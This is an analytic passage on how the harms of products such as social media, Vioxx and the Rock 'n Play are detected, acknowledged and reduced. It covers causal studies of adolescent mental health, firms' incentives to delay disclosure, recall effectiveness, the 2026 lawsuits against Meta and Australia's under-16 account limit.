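Researchers have run hardly any trials with adolescents. The participants in Burnell and colleagues' analysis were all college students or adults, and their average age was 23. The British government commissioned a pilot study of restrictions on 13- to 17-year-olds, including a limit of 15 minutes a day, but Savanta's report on it, *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), is based on qualitative research and cannot provide an effect size.

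### The dispute over adolescents

Haidt and Rausch separate whether social media is safe for adolescents today from whether it caused the decline in their mental health during the 2010s. On safety, they count depression and direct harms such as bullying and sexual blackmail, and cite companies' internal research. Direct harms are much easier to attribute. If a stranger uses Snapchat to blackmail a boy over his photographs, the connection is clear without a background rate. In one Instagram survey, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that direct harms affect millions of adolescents a year.

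The scientific dispute is mostly about depression and anxiety. To show that modest effects matter, Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. That threshold is 1.43 standard deviations below the average, so about 7.7 percent of people fall below it. If cutting back on social media raised everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, about 5 percent would fall below it, roughly a third fewer.

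The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 0.22. With the 0.06 from the Facebook experiment, the share falls only to 6.8 percent, a reduction of about a ninth. The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits equally and that people near the threshold respond like the volunteers in the trials.

Critics argue that such effects are too small to explain the historical decline. Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved mood in that age group by about 17 percent of that amount. Regional differences are another problem for Haidt and Rausch's argument. Helliwell and colleagues found that young people rated their lives lower than in 2006–2010 only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although adolescents elsewhere use social media in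 similar ways. Haidt and Rausch point to a different survey, in which life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018.

Felton gives the best answer to the argument from small effects. The trials measure the effects of one person quitting for a few weeks, after years of use, while friends stay online. Haidt and Twenge are concerned with the effects of a whole generation joining and staying for years. A girl who learned at 13 to compare herself with influencers may not lose the habit in three weeks, and quitting alone may cut her off from her friends. Some evidence suggests that users feel trapped this way. In a study of college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, many wanted payment to leave TikTok or Instagram by themselves but would have paid to have everyone in their community leave.

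This argument shows that the trials cannot rule out a large effect on society, but not that one exists. The Facebook rollout comes closest to a test because whole campuses joined at the same time. Its estimate of 0.085 is only slightly higher than the 0.060 for individuals who quit Facebook in 2020. Either peer effects were modest, or early Facebook was too new and limited to produce them. Felton recommends trials that randomly assign whole groups, such as schools, to restrict social media, which would be more informative than another trial of individuals.

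The two sides also disagree about how much evidence is needed before acting. Haidt and Rausch want policymakers to ask only whether harm is more likely than not, because they think making children wait until 16 to use social media would do little harm if the fears proved wrong. Sophie Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, in another chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, warn that policies based on overstated evidence can have harmful unintended effects.

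Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski also compared three American expert reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that they shared less than 1 percent of their sources. The Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesperson on public health, called for limits on children's access to social media. The National Academies of Sciences concluded that the research did not support causal claims about the whole population. The experts therefore disagreed partly because they had read different studies.

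In March 2026, Helliwell and colleagues argued that heavy social media use is an important but incomplete explanation for young people's unhappiness in some countries. They may be right, but the causal evidence for a small average harm to adults is stronger than the evidence for any particular effect on adolescents. Years of heavy use could harm an adolescent slightly or substantially.

### Dating the evidence

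The dates are less disputed than the size of the harm.

| Date | Event | Time since Facebook's release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Facebook opens at Harvard | — |
| September 2005 | About 85 percent of students at colleges with access have profiles | 1 year 7 months |
| Spring 2008 | The student survey used in the rollout study ends | About 4 years |
| 2011 | The American Academy of Pediatrics warns of "Facebook depression" | About 7 years |
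| June 2012 | Facebook has 955 million monthly users | 8 years 4 months |
| 2016 | A researcher publishes an early randomized trial of quitting Facebook | About 12 years |
| 2019 | The first version of the four-week deactivation study appears | About 15 years |
| 2023 | The US Surgeon General issues an advisory on social media and young people | About 19 years |

The detection lag is about seven years if the pediatricians' warning counts as the first signal, although they had little evidence for it, and about 12 years if the signal has to come from an experiment. The first credible causal estimate arguably came from the first version of a study by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), released seven years after Facebook approached a billion users.

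The data for the rollout study existed by 2008, but Braghieri and colleagues published their analysis only in 2022. Whether the harm was detectable in 2008 depends on the method. In a discussion of Eckles's critique, the economist Scott Cunningham notes that the older standard technique showed no clear effect when used to trace the results over time. Techniques that economists developed around 2020 did show an effect.

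An experiment could have provided evidence much sooner. The four-week study needed little more than advertisements, payments and questionnaires, and Facebook had enough users for a large trial within a few years of its release.

For adolescents with smartphones, 2012 is a fairer starting date than 2004, because Haidt and Rausch say constant access to social media began around then. Twenge blamed smartphones and social media for worsening mental health in a 2017 book, five years later. The Surgeon General's advisory came in 2023, when children who had been 11 in 2012 were 22.

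The end of the acknowledgement lag is harder to date. The advisory warned of a "profound risk" to young people's mental health, but the Surgeon General does not regulate the platforms, and the companies still dispute the harm. The lag is about 12 years from the pediatricians' warning, or seven from the 2016 trial, if the advisory counts as acknowledgement. If only a government restriction counts, the lag ended in Australia in December 2025, when the minimum age for ten platforms rose to 16, and continues in the United States.

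## Why makers acknowledge harm late

Merck sold Vioxx for more than four years after the VIGOR trial, and Fisher-Price sold the Rock 'n Play for more than six years after its first report of a death. Social media companies still deny designing their apps to addict young people. One reason for such delays is that acknowledging a harm costs a company money immediately, while waiting may let it avoid paying at all. But delays also happen in companies where nobody means to hide anything.

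### Comparing the costs of acting and waiting

Suppose a company has evidence that its product injures people, and nobody outside the company has noticed. If it acts now, it loses sales and in effect admits liability for the injuries so far. If it waits, it pays only if somebody discovers the harm. A company that cares only about money will wait when

A > q × D

Here A is the cost of acting now, q is the chance of discovery, and D is what discovery would cost in damages, fines and lost sales.

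For example, acting now might cost a company $120 million in lost profit and $30 million in compensation, a total of $150 million. The company estimates a 30 percent chance that others will discover the harm if it waits, which would cost it $300 million. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.3 × $300 million = $90 million, so keeping quiet saves the company $60 million on average. Acting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 150/300, or 50 percent.

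| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | 0.3 × 300 = $90 million | Wait |
| Discovery also brings a $17 million fine | $150 million | 0.3 × 317 = $95 million | Wait |
| A likely whistleblower, or outside access to data, doubles the chance of discovery | $150 million | 0.6 × 300 = $180 million | Act |
| Concealment, if discovered, costs another $250 million in lost reputation | $150 million | 0.3 × 550 = $165 million | Act |
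| The same, but acting now also costs $50 million in lost reputation | $200 million | 0.3 × 550 = $165 million | Wait |

A modest fine would not change the answer in this example because the company has only a 30 percent chance of paying it. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to do so.

Raising the chance of discovery works better, and both whistleblowers and outside researchers can do that. But a whistleblower can usually reveal only what the company has already learned, so a company can protect itself by not studying its product. Researchers with access to the company's data can find harms that nobody inside has looked for.

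Concern for its reputation can lead a company to disclose a defect or to hide it. Customers may punish a cover-up, but they may also avoid a company that has just announced a dangerous defect. After a wave of toy recalls in 2007, manufacturers with recalls sold fewer toys of the recalled types that Christmas. Sales of their other types of toys did not suffer, but the industry as a whole sold less, so companies with no recalls may have lost sales too.

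Waiting also makes it harder to act later. Suppose that after two years the company owes injured customers another $60 million, and everything else is the same. Acting at that point would cost $210 million, because the company would pay all of the extra amount. The expected cost of waiting would rise only to 0.3 × $360 million = $108 million. Waiting would then be $102 million cheaper than acting, up from $60 million.

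With a 30 percent chance of discovery, the company also expects to pay only 30 cents for each dollar of harm to the people it injures. For it to pay the full cost on average, courts would have to award about 3.3 times the harm each time it was caught. This is one argument for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to the victim.

### Delay without bad faith

The example assumes that the company knows its product is harmful. Early evidence is usually ambiguous, and doubt makes waiting look even better. If managers think there is a 40 percent chance that the harm is real, they expect to pay only 40 percent of the compensation or damages, but a withdrawal would still cost the full $120 million in profit even if the product turned out to be safe. The expected cost of withdrawal is 120 + 0.4 × 30 = $132 million, compared with 0.4 × 90 = $36 million for waiting. An honest manager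 would also worry about taking a useful product away from customers for no reason.

People tend to accept evidence more readily when it suits them. Merck's naproxen explanation was plausible and also allowed the company to keep selling Vioxx. An employee who believes a convenient explanation is not lying, and may not realize that its convenience makes it more persuasive. Fines can't easily deter this kind of error because the employee doesn't think there is anything to report.

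Information may also fail to reach anyone who would understand it. Doctors knew as early as 1996 that swallowing more than one magnet can rupture a child's intestine. Toy makers assumed that small objects pass harmlessly through the body, and did not learn otherwise until the first recall for this hazard, in March 2006. Within a company, one department may answer complaints while another designs the product, and each may assume that the other, or the regulator, is responsible for noticing a pattern.

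These explanations are compatible with the financial one. A company that would lose money by finding a harm has little reason to improve how its departments share complaints.

### Toy recalls

Toy recalls provide some evidence on why companies are slow to act. *Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) analyzed 528 American toy recalls by 216 companies between 1993 and 2008. According to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, companies issued 62 percent of these recalls before anyone had reported an injury or damage. These preventive recalls came about 750 days after the toy went on sale, roughly 150 days later than recalls that followed an injury. The researchers suggest that companies delay preventive recalls to protect their market value, since investors often see such recalls as admissions of guilt.

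That fits the model, because the chance of discovery is low before anyone is hurt. However, the study measured time from the first sale, not from when the company learned of the defect. A maker learns early about a toy that injures children in its first months, but may not notice a defect that has hurt nobody until a routine inspection two years later. Preventive recalls could therefore come later even if every company acted on the day it found the problem.

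Design flaws accounted for 76 percent of the toy recalls, and those recalls took about 130 days longer than recalls for manufacturing faults. A toy company usually designs its own products and pays others to make them, so recalling a bad design means blaming itself. But manufacturing faults are also easier to trace. Lead paint, for example, may come from a single supplier and affect several companies, so when one company discovers the problem, the others learn of it too. Toy companies were also slower to recall products than the retailers who sold them. Retailers hear from customers sooner, but they have less to lose by withdrawing somebody else's product.

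Hora, Bapuji and Etayankara Muralidharan of MacEwan University later studied 833 recalls by 445 companies between 1988 and 2018, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*. When the hazard was severe, recalls took longer for expensive toys, for design defects and for companies that had recalled products before, according to MacEwan University (2021). Muralidharan suggests that companies with experience of recalls know how much recalls cost. The result for expensive toys also fits the model, since refunds cost more, but such toys may simply sell in smaller numbers and so take longer to injure anyone. The researchers say that carmakers with experience of recalls, by contrast, tend to act quickly on severe problems.

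### Late reports about medical devices

Medical-device records come closer to measuring delay itself, because they include the date when the manufacturer learned of a problem. American manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared that date with the date the FDA received each of 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

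| Time from notification to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports definitely missed the deadline, or 16 percent of those with usable dates. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the problem. BMJ Group announced a total of over 1.2 million, but that figure includes reports with missing or invalid dates.

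Seven percent of death reports were definitely late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. The pattern should be reversed if companies were mainly hiding their worst cases. This is only weak evidence of good faith, though, because deaths are harder to hide and MedTech Dive notes that manufacturers often misclassify them as injuries or malfunctions.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that they came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints it had held back. If so, BD had the information but had not recognized that it needed to be reported. Everhart and colleagues could not determine manufacturers' motives. They argue that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers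 to think the FDA will tolerate late reports, and that the deadline is feasible because most reports arrive on time.

The most serious delays may involve reports that are not counted until somebody investigates. Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

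### Fines for reporting late

When a company reports a household product's hazard late, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a civil penalty of at most $17.15 million for a related series of violations. That is about half of Fisher-Price's 2017 revenue from the Rock 'n Play, but a tiny part of the revenue from a popular phone.

The exercise company Peloton agreed to pay close to the maximum fine for reporting late. In December 2018, it began receiving reports that its Tread+ treadmill had pulled people underneath. By the time it notified the commission, it had more than 150 reports involving people, pets or objects, including the death of a child and 13 injuries. Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills in May 2021. In January 2023, it agreed to pay $16 million for reporting late and another $3 million for distributing recalled machines. The treadmills cost about $4,295 each,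 so the fine for late reporting was about 3 percent of total sales of around $537 million.

Criminal cases can cost much more. The Chinese manufacturer Gree and its subsidiaries agreed in 2021 to pay $91 million over dehumidifiers that could catch fire. They had sold about 2.5 million in the United States at $110 to $400 each, so the penalty was between 9 and 33 percent of retail sales. A jury also convicted two executives at Gree's American company of failing to report the hazard, and both received prison sentences. An executive who delays reporting has more to fear from prison than from a company fine, which shareholders ultimately pay. But prosecutors very rarely bring such criminal cases, so most executives can reasonably expect to avoid one.

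### Meta's internal research

Social media companies can study their users far more closely than a toy maker can. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal research from Facebook (now Meta). Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied the documents before leaving the company, and she testified to the Senate that October. One slide from 2019 read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

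Facebook objected that the figure of one in three applied only to girls who already had body image problems. The survey asked about 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. On 11 of them, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The company also pointed out that some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers, and that the surveys recorded users' opinions and could not establish cause.

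By 2019, about two years before the public saw it, Meta had a signal that Instagram might be harming users. An internal slide attributed harm to the company's own product. That was enough for a signal, which needs only to justify investigation. The objections to the headlines are still fair, because people are poor judges of what causes their moods, and a girl with body image problems might have felt just as bad without Instagram.

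An experiment described in later court filings gives better evidence of cause. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study people who stopped using Facebook. School districts suing Meta said in a filing, made public in November 2025, that people who quit for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project. One employee compared keeping quiet about the results to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

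Meta replied that the study was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them expected to feel better without it. The published experiments have the same weakness. It is a reason to interpret the result cautiously and run a better study rather than to stop investigating. However, the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which documents to quote. Meta also gave up control over the results of the much larger deactivation experiment of 2020, which it would probably not have done if it were determined to suppress all such evidence.

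These disclosures may also discourage companies from doing research. Meta's studies became evidence against it, while a competitor that never asked its users about their mood has no such documents for lawyers to find. Giving outsiders access to company data would reduce that advantage.

### The trials of 2026

The Wall Street Journal's reports prompted a group of state attorneys general to investigate, and 29 states sued Meta in 2023, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Thousands of individuals, school districts and local governments have also sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok or Snap. Several cases reached court in 2026:

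| Date | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico against Meta, over harm to children | Jury verdict with a $375 million penalty |
| March 25 | A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury verdict of $6 million |
| August 6 | New Mexico against Meta, second phase | Judge orders $567 million for youth mental health |
| August 26 | State attorneys general against Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion |
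| October 21 | New Mexico against Meta, over privacy | Judge orders a $25 billion penalty |
| November 2 | Two teenagers against Snap, Los Angeles | Settlement during jury selection |

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, blamed the companies for an addiction that began in childhood and worsened her psychological problems. American law generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts, so her lawyers blamed design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury decided that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

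Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on June 9 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13 (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app."

In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden how much its apps harmed mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that in August a judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay for treatment and prevention. Meta said it would appeal the March verdict.

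Meta settled with the attorneys general less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that $12 billion is guaranteed and about $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not count as a maker acknowledging harm. The full $17 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

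The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. In the model, this raises the chance that someone outside the company will discover a harm. But the auditor's job is to check that Meta keeps to the agreement, and the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so researchers and parents may learn little from them.

The largest penalty concerned privacy rather than mental health. A jury found that Facebook had misled users about their privacy, in a case that followed the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's use of data from about 87 million profiles. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the penalty could have reached $219 billion, at up to $5,000 for each of nearly 44 million violations, before the judge reduced it to $25 billion. New Mexico had argued that Meta would change only if a penalty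 affected its share price. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the shares traded 2 percent higher after the ruling. Investors may have expected a larger penalty or a successful appeal, and Meta was also due to report its earnings that day.

### What a verdict establishes about causation

A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, which is a much lower standard than scientists normally use. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. Meta is correct that mental health has many causes, but under this definition that does not contradict the verdict.

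The jury also considered one person, while the causal studies estimate averages. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that early Facebook raised the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent, which implies that about 2 of every 27 depressed students would not have been depressed without it. On that figure alone, a depressed student picked at random would probably have been depressed anyway. A jury can still reasonably blame an app for harming a particular person if there is evidence about how she used the app and how her health changed.

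The verdict cannot show how many other young people the apps have harmed. Lawyers and courts choose test cases, and Kaley may be quite unlike the typical user. Her case also depended on features such as autoplay. The main experiments did not measure the effects of such features separately, because participants gave up the whole app. The New Mexico judge's ruling does concern a whole population, but it is a legal finding that Meta contributed to a crisis, and it does not measure how much.

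Verdicts provide better evidence about a company's conduct than research does, because lawyers, unlike researchers, can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. A Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, a finding that California law allows only on clear and convincing evidence. An appeals court could still overturn it.

Settlements prevent juries from testing the evidence further. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that two teenagers, the next chosen for trial after Kaley, settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. Meta then settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, and Snap did the same on November 2, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Companies have the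 most reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so even a long list of verdicts would be a biased sample of the claims.

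## How far exposure falls after a harm is acknowledged

Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx ended sales in a day, but Fisher-Price's recall of the Rock 'n Play left an unknown number of the sleepers in people's homes. How quickly exposure falls depends largely on who has to act. A company can stop selling a product on its own, while a warning works only if doctors or users follow it, and a recall requires owners to cooperate when they may never hear about it.

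Less use does not always mean less harm, because people usually replace a product with something else. The number of injuries prevented is roughly the fall in exposure multiplied by the difference in risk between the old product and its replacement. If every Vioxx patient had switched to a drug that caused three extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patient-years, instead of the 7.2 found in the APPROVe trial, the withdrawal would have prevented 4.2 per 1,000 patient-years.

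### Withdrawing a drug

The average American Vioxx prescription lasted about 25 days, so most patients would have run out within about a month of the withdrawal even if they had missed the news.

Celebrex was the obvious replacement, but in December 2004 a cancer-prevention trial linked it to heart attacks as well. Pfizer's revenue from Celebrex fell from about $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005. In April 2005, Pfizer withdrew Bextra, a third COX-2 inhibitor, and the FDA asked for boxed warnings about heart risk on Celebrex and the older prescription anti-inflammatory drugs.

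Patients who still needed an anti-inflammatory drug therefore mostly had to choose among drugs that carried some heart risk. Those who switched to naproxen probably reduced their risk, while those who switched to diclofenac may not have. Both groups also lost the stomach protection that had been the reason for taking Vioxx.

### Warning doctors and patients

The April 2002 change to Vioxx's label had no obvious effect that year. COX-2 inhibitors' share of anti-inflammatory prescribing stayed at its 2001 level of 61 percent. The share had been growing quickly until then, so publicity about the VIGOR trial may have slowed its growth, or most suitable patients may already have switched. The figures also combine Vioxx with Celebrex, so a switch from one to the other would not show.

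Other warnings have had larger effects, though not always the intended ones. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies of warnings about 16 drugs or drug classes. Warnings about a specific drug often cut its use sharply. When the FDA advised closer monitoring of patients, doctors tended to prescribe less of the drug, and they increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced use in other groups too.

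In 2003 and 2004, the FDA warned that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts and behavior in children and adolescents. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) examined records from 11 American health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was below what the earlier trend predicted by 31 percent among adolescents, 24 percent among young adults and 14.5 percent among older adults, although the boxed warning of October 2004 concerned only children and adolescents.

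Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22 percent among adolescents and 34 percent among young adults, while the number of suicides did not change. Lu and colleagues treated the poisonings as a sign of suicide attempts and suggested that some depressed people had gone without treatment. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. The study is good evidence that a warning can cut use by nearly a third, but much weaker evidence that this one did more harm than good.

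### What the correction rate counts

Household products are often already in people's homes when they are recalled. The Consumer Product Safety Commission judges recalls by the correction rate, the share of recalled units that are refunded, replaced, repaired or destroyed. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall rate of 65 percent for 865 cases that the commission closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. Commission staff put the rate at about 6 percent for units already in consumers' hands.

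The gap arises because the overall rate includes products that nobody has bought yet. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 heaters, of which 600 are in warehouses and shops and 400 are in homes. It destroys all 600 unsold heaters and gets back 40 from homes. The correction rate is 64 percent, but only 10 percent of the heaters in homes are gone. Destroying unsold stock prevents new exposure without reducing the exposure of people who already own the product.

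Children's products show a similar gap. The advocacy group Kids In Danger requested company progress reports on 96 recalls from 2022 and received 34 that were complete enough to use. In those 34, companies had corrected an average of 22 percent of the units held by consumers, according to the group's *Recall Reality* (2024). The report gives the overall correction rate as 46 percent in one place and 43 percent in another.

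The 22 percent may not be typical. Companies had blocked the release of 23 of the reports under section 6(b), including one on 2.2 million baby rockers, and the recalls in those reports were on average 4.7 times as large as those with complete reports. Kids In Danger presumes that these recalls went badly, but nobody outside the companies and the commission can check. Also, if the 22 percent average gives every recall equal weight, a recall of 84 toy mirrors counts as much as a recall of a million strollers.

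Some of the other 78 percent of products may have been thrown away, so the correction rate does not show that they are all still with consumers, as Kids In Danger also concludes. An owner who throws a product away after hearing about a recall removes the danger without adding to the correction rate. A stroller that went to the dump years before the recall counts as uncorrected too. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the commission for having no measure of whether recalls work other than the correction rate, and noted that people may simply throw away cheap products.

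CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012) estimates correction rates for recalled products still in use. Commission staff studied 32 recalls of cribs and strollers, covering more than 13 million units. On average, companies had corrected 15 percent of the units sold. The staff estimated that only 6.3 million units were still in use, based on the ages at which children outgrow these products and how often families pass them on. Counting only those units raised the average correction rate to 20 percent. This figure still leaves out owners who discarded a crib because of the recall.

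### Getting owners to respond

Companies often cannot reach owners because they do not know who the owners are. In the crib and stroller recalls, companies tried to contact only about 467,000 customers directly. A home-shopping company that had its customers' addresses reported a response rate of 60 percent.

Registration cards help somewhat in getting recalled products repaired. In 1993, the United States began requiring makers of child car seats to include a postage-paid registration card. The share of seats that parents registered then rose from 3 percent to an average of 27 percent, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8 to 21.5 percent. If the cards caused the whole increase in repairs, every three additional registrations led to about one additional repair.

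Owners also weigh the trouble of responding to a recall against the value of the product. British research from 2000, which the CPSC staff cite, found that recalls usually recovered fewer than 10 percent of items costing under £10, but 44 to 51 percent of more expensive ones.

The Galaxy Note 7 was expensive, and its owners could exchange it or get their money back. Samsung announced in December 2016, eight weeks after recalling all the phones, that owners had returned more than 93 percent of those sold in the United States. It then sent out a software update that stopped the rest from charging. A company can change an internet-connected product, including an AI model, this way without waiting for owners to act, but Fisher-Price could not disable the sleepers in people's homes.

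### Deaths after the Rock 'n Play recall

At least eight babies died in a Rock 'n Play after the April 2019 recall, according to *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), a statement by a CPSC commissioner. The commissioner put total deaths at more than 90 and blamed the terms of the recall for leaving sleepers in use.

Fisher-Price offered refunds only to people who had bought the sleeper during one six-month period, and required a receipt for a full refund. Everyone else could get a voucher for other Fisher-Price products. Owners had to wait three or four months for either, by which time many of their babies would have outgrown the sleeper. The company also put the recall information deep in its website, behind advertisements for its products. The commissioner, who had owned a Rock 'n Play, threw it away rather than accept a voucher.

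These terms gave owners little reason to respond, but they do not show how many sleepers a full refund would have recovered. The number that remained in use is not public either. The commissioner says section 6(b) kept the commission from publishing it, and notes that Fisher-Price could have done so voluntarily.

The deaths give a rough idea of how far use fell. More than 80 babies died in the nine and a half years before the recall, or nearly nine a year. Eight died in the next three years and nine months, or about two a year, a fall of roughly three-quarters. Some of that fall would have happened as soon as sales ended, because babies outgrow the sleeper within months. The true fall may be smaller, because families may report deaths years late, or larger, because publicity may have made them more likely to report the later deaths. Some babies in both periods might have died even in a crib.

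At CPSC's 2017 recall workshop, an official asked whether injury trends mattered more than the response rate, according to the commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018* (2018). Injury trends are closer to what matters, but the Rock 'n Play shows how hard they are to interpret when injuries are rare and nobody counts the users.

Parents could also replace the sleeper with a similar product. When the commissioner wrote in January 2023, Fisher-Price was still selling its Infant-to-Toddler Rocker, in which at least 13 babies had died. Congress had already banned infant sleep products with an incline of more than ten degrees, but the commission had not decided whether the ban covered a product sold as a rocker.

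### Australia's limit on social media accounts

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The platforms include Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty.

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. But many children have several accounts, including some they no longer use, so the total is a poor measure of how many stopped using social media.

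eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the limit took effect and again in March and April:

| | Before | After about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest, which the limit did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
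| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The share of children with accounts fell by a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. Children can, for example, watch YouTube without logging in or borrow a parent's account. They also used messaging services and online games more often.

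Parents reported a larger fall in a separate eSafety survey, where the share who said their child had an account dropped from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. The surveys covered different families and slightly different ages, which may explain part of the gap, but some parents probably also no longer knew what their children were doing.

About half of the children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had estimated their age wrongly. Others had listed their age as 16 or above.

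Two independent studies also found little change in use. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 for the Act's first three months. More than 85 percent of those under 16 kept using restricted platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15 to 19 percent of adolescents used fake accounts and 9 to 29 percent used someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. The age limit may therefore have prevented some growth in use, although each age group was small.

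The other study asked 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 about their social media use in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. Other influences on teenagers' habits could have changed between the surveys, so this comparison cannot isolate the law's effect.

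Enforcement may still increase the ban's effect. Platforms face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about 35 million US dollars), and the government has announced plans to double them (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). In October, the communications minister announced legal action over Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, as The News International (2026) reported in *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*.

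### Whether Australian children are better off

eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or well-being after three months. Most children (65 percent) said the limit had not affected them, 20 percent reported negative effects and 11.5 percent reported positive ones.

The survey could not have detected a plausible benefit from losing an account, so it is not good evidence that social media accounts are harmless. Suppose losing an account improves a child's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, about the improvement among adults who quit Facebook in the Meta experiment. Only about 10 percent of the children surveyed lost their last account, so the average for all children would improve by 0.006. By the 16/d² rule of thumb, a trial would need about 440,000 children in each group to detect that. Even if each child who lost their last account improved by 0.22,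 it would need about 33,000. Surveying the same children twice reduces these numbers, but 803 children are still far too few.

The survey also had no comparison group. It began near the end of the Australian school year and followed up during the next one, and this timing could have hidden or created a small change in mood. eSafety considers it too early to judge the policy because platforms have not yet carried out the removals that were supposed to produce the benefits. Its surveys will continue until late 2027.

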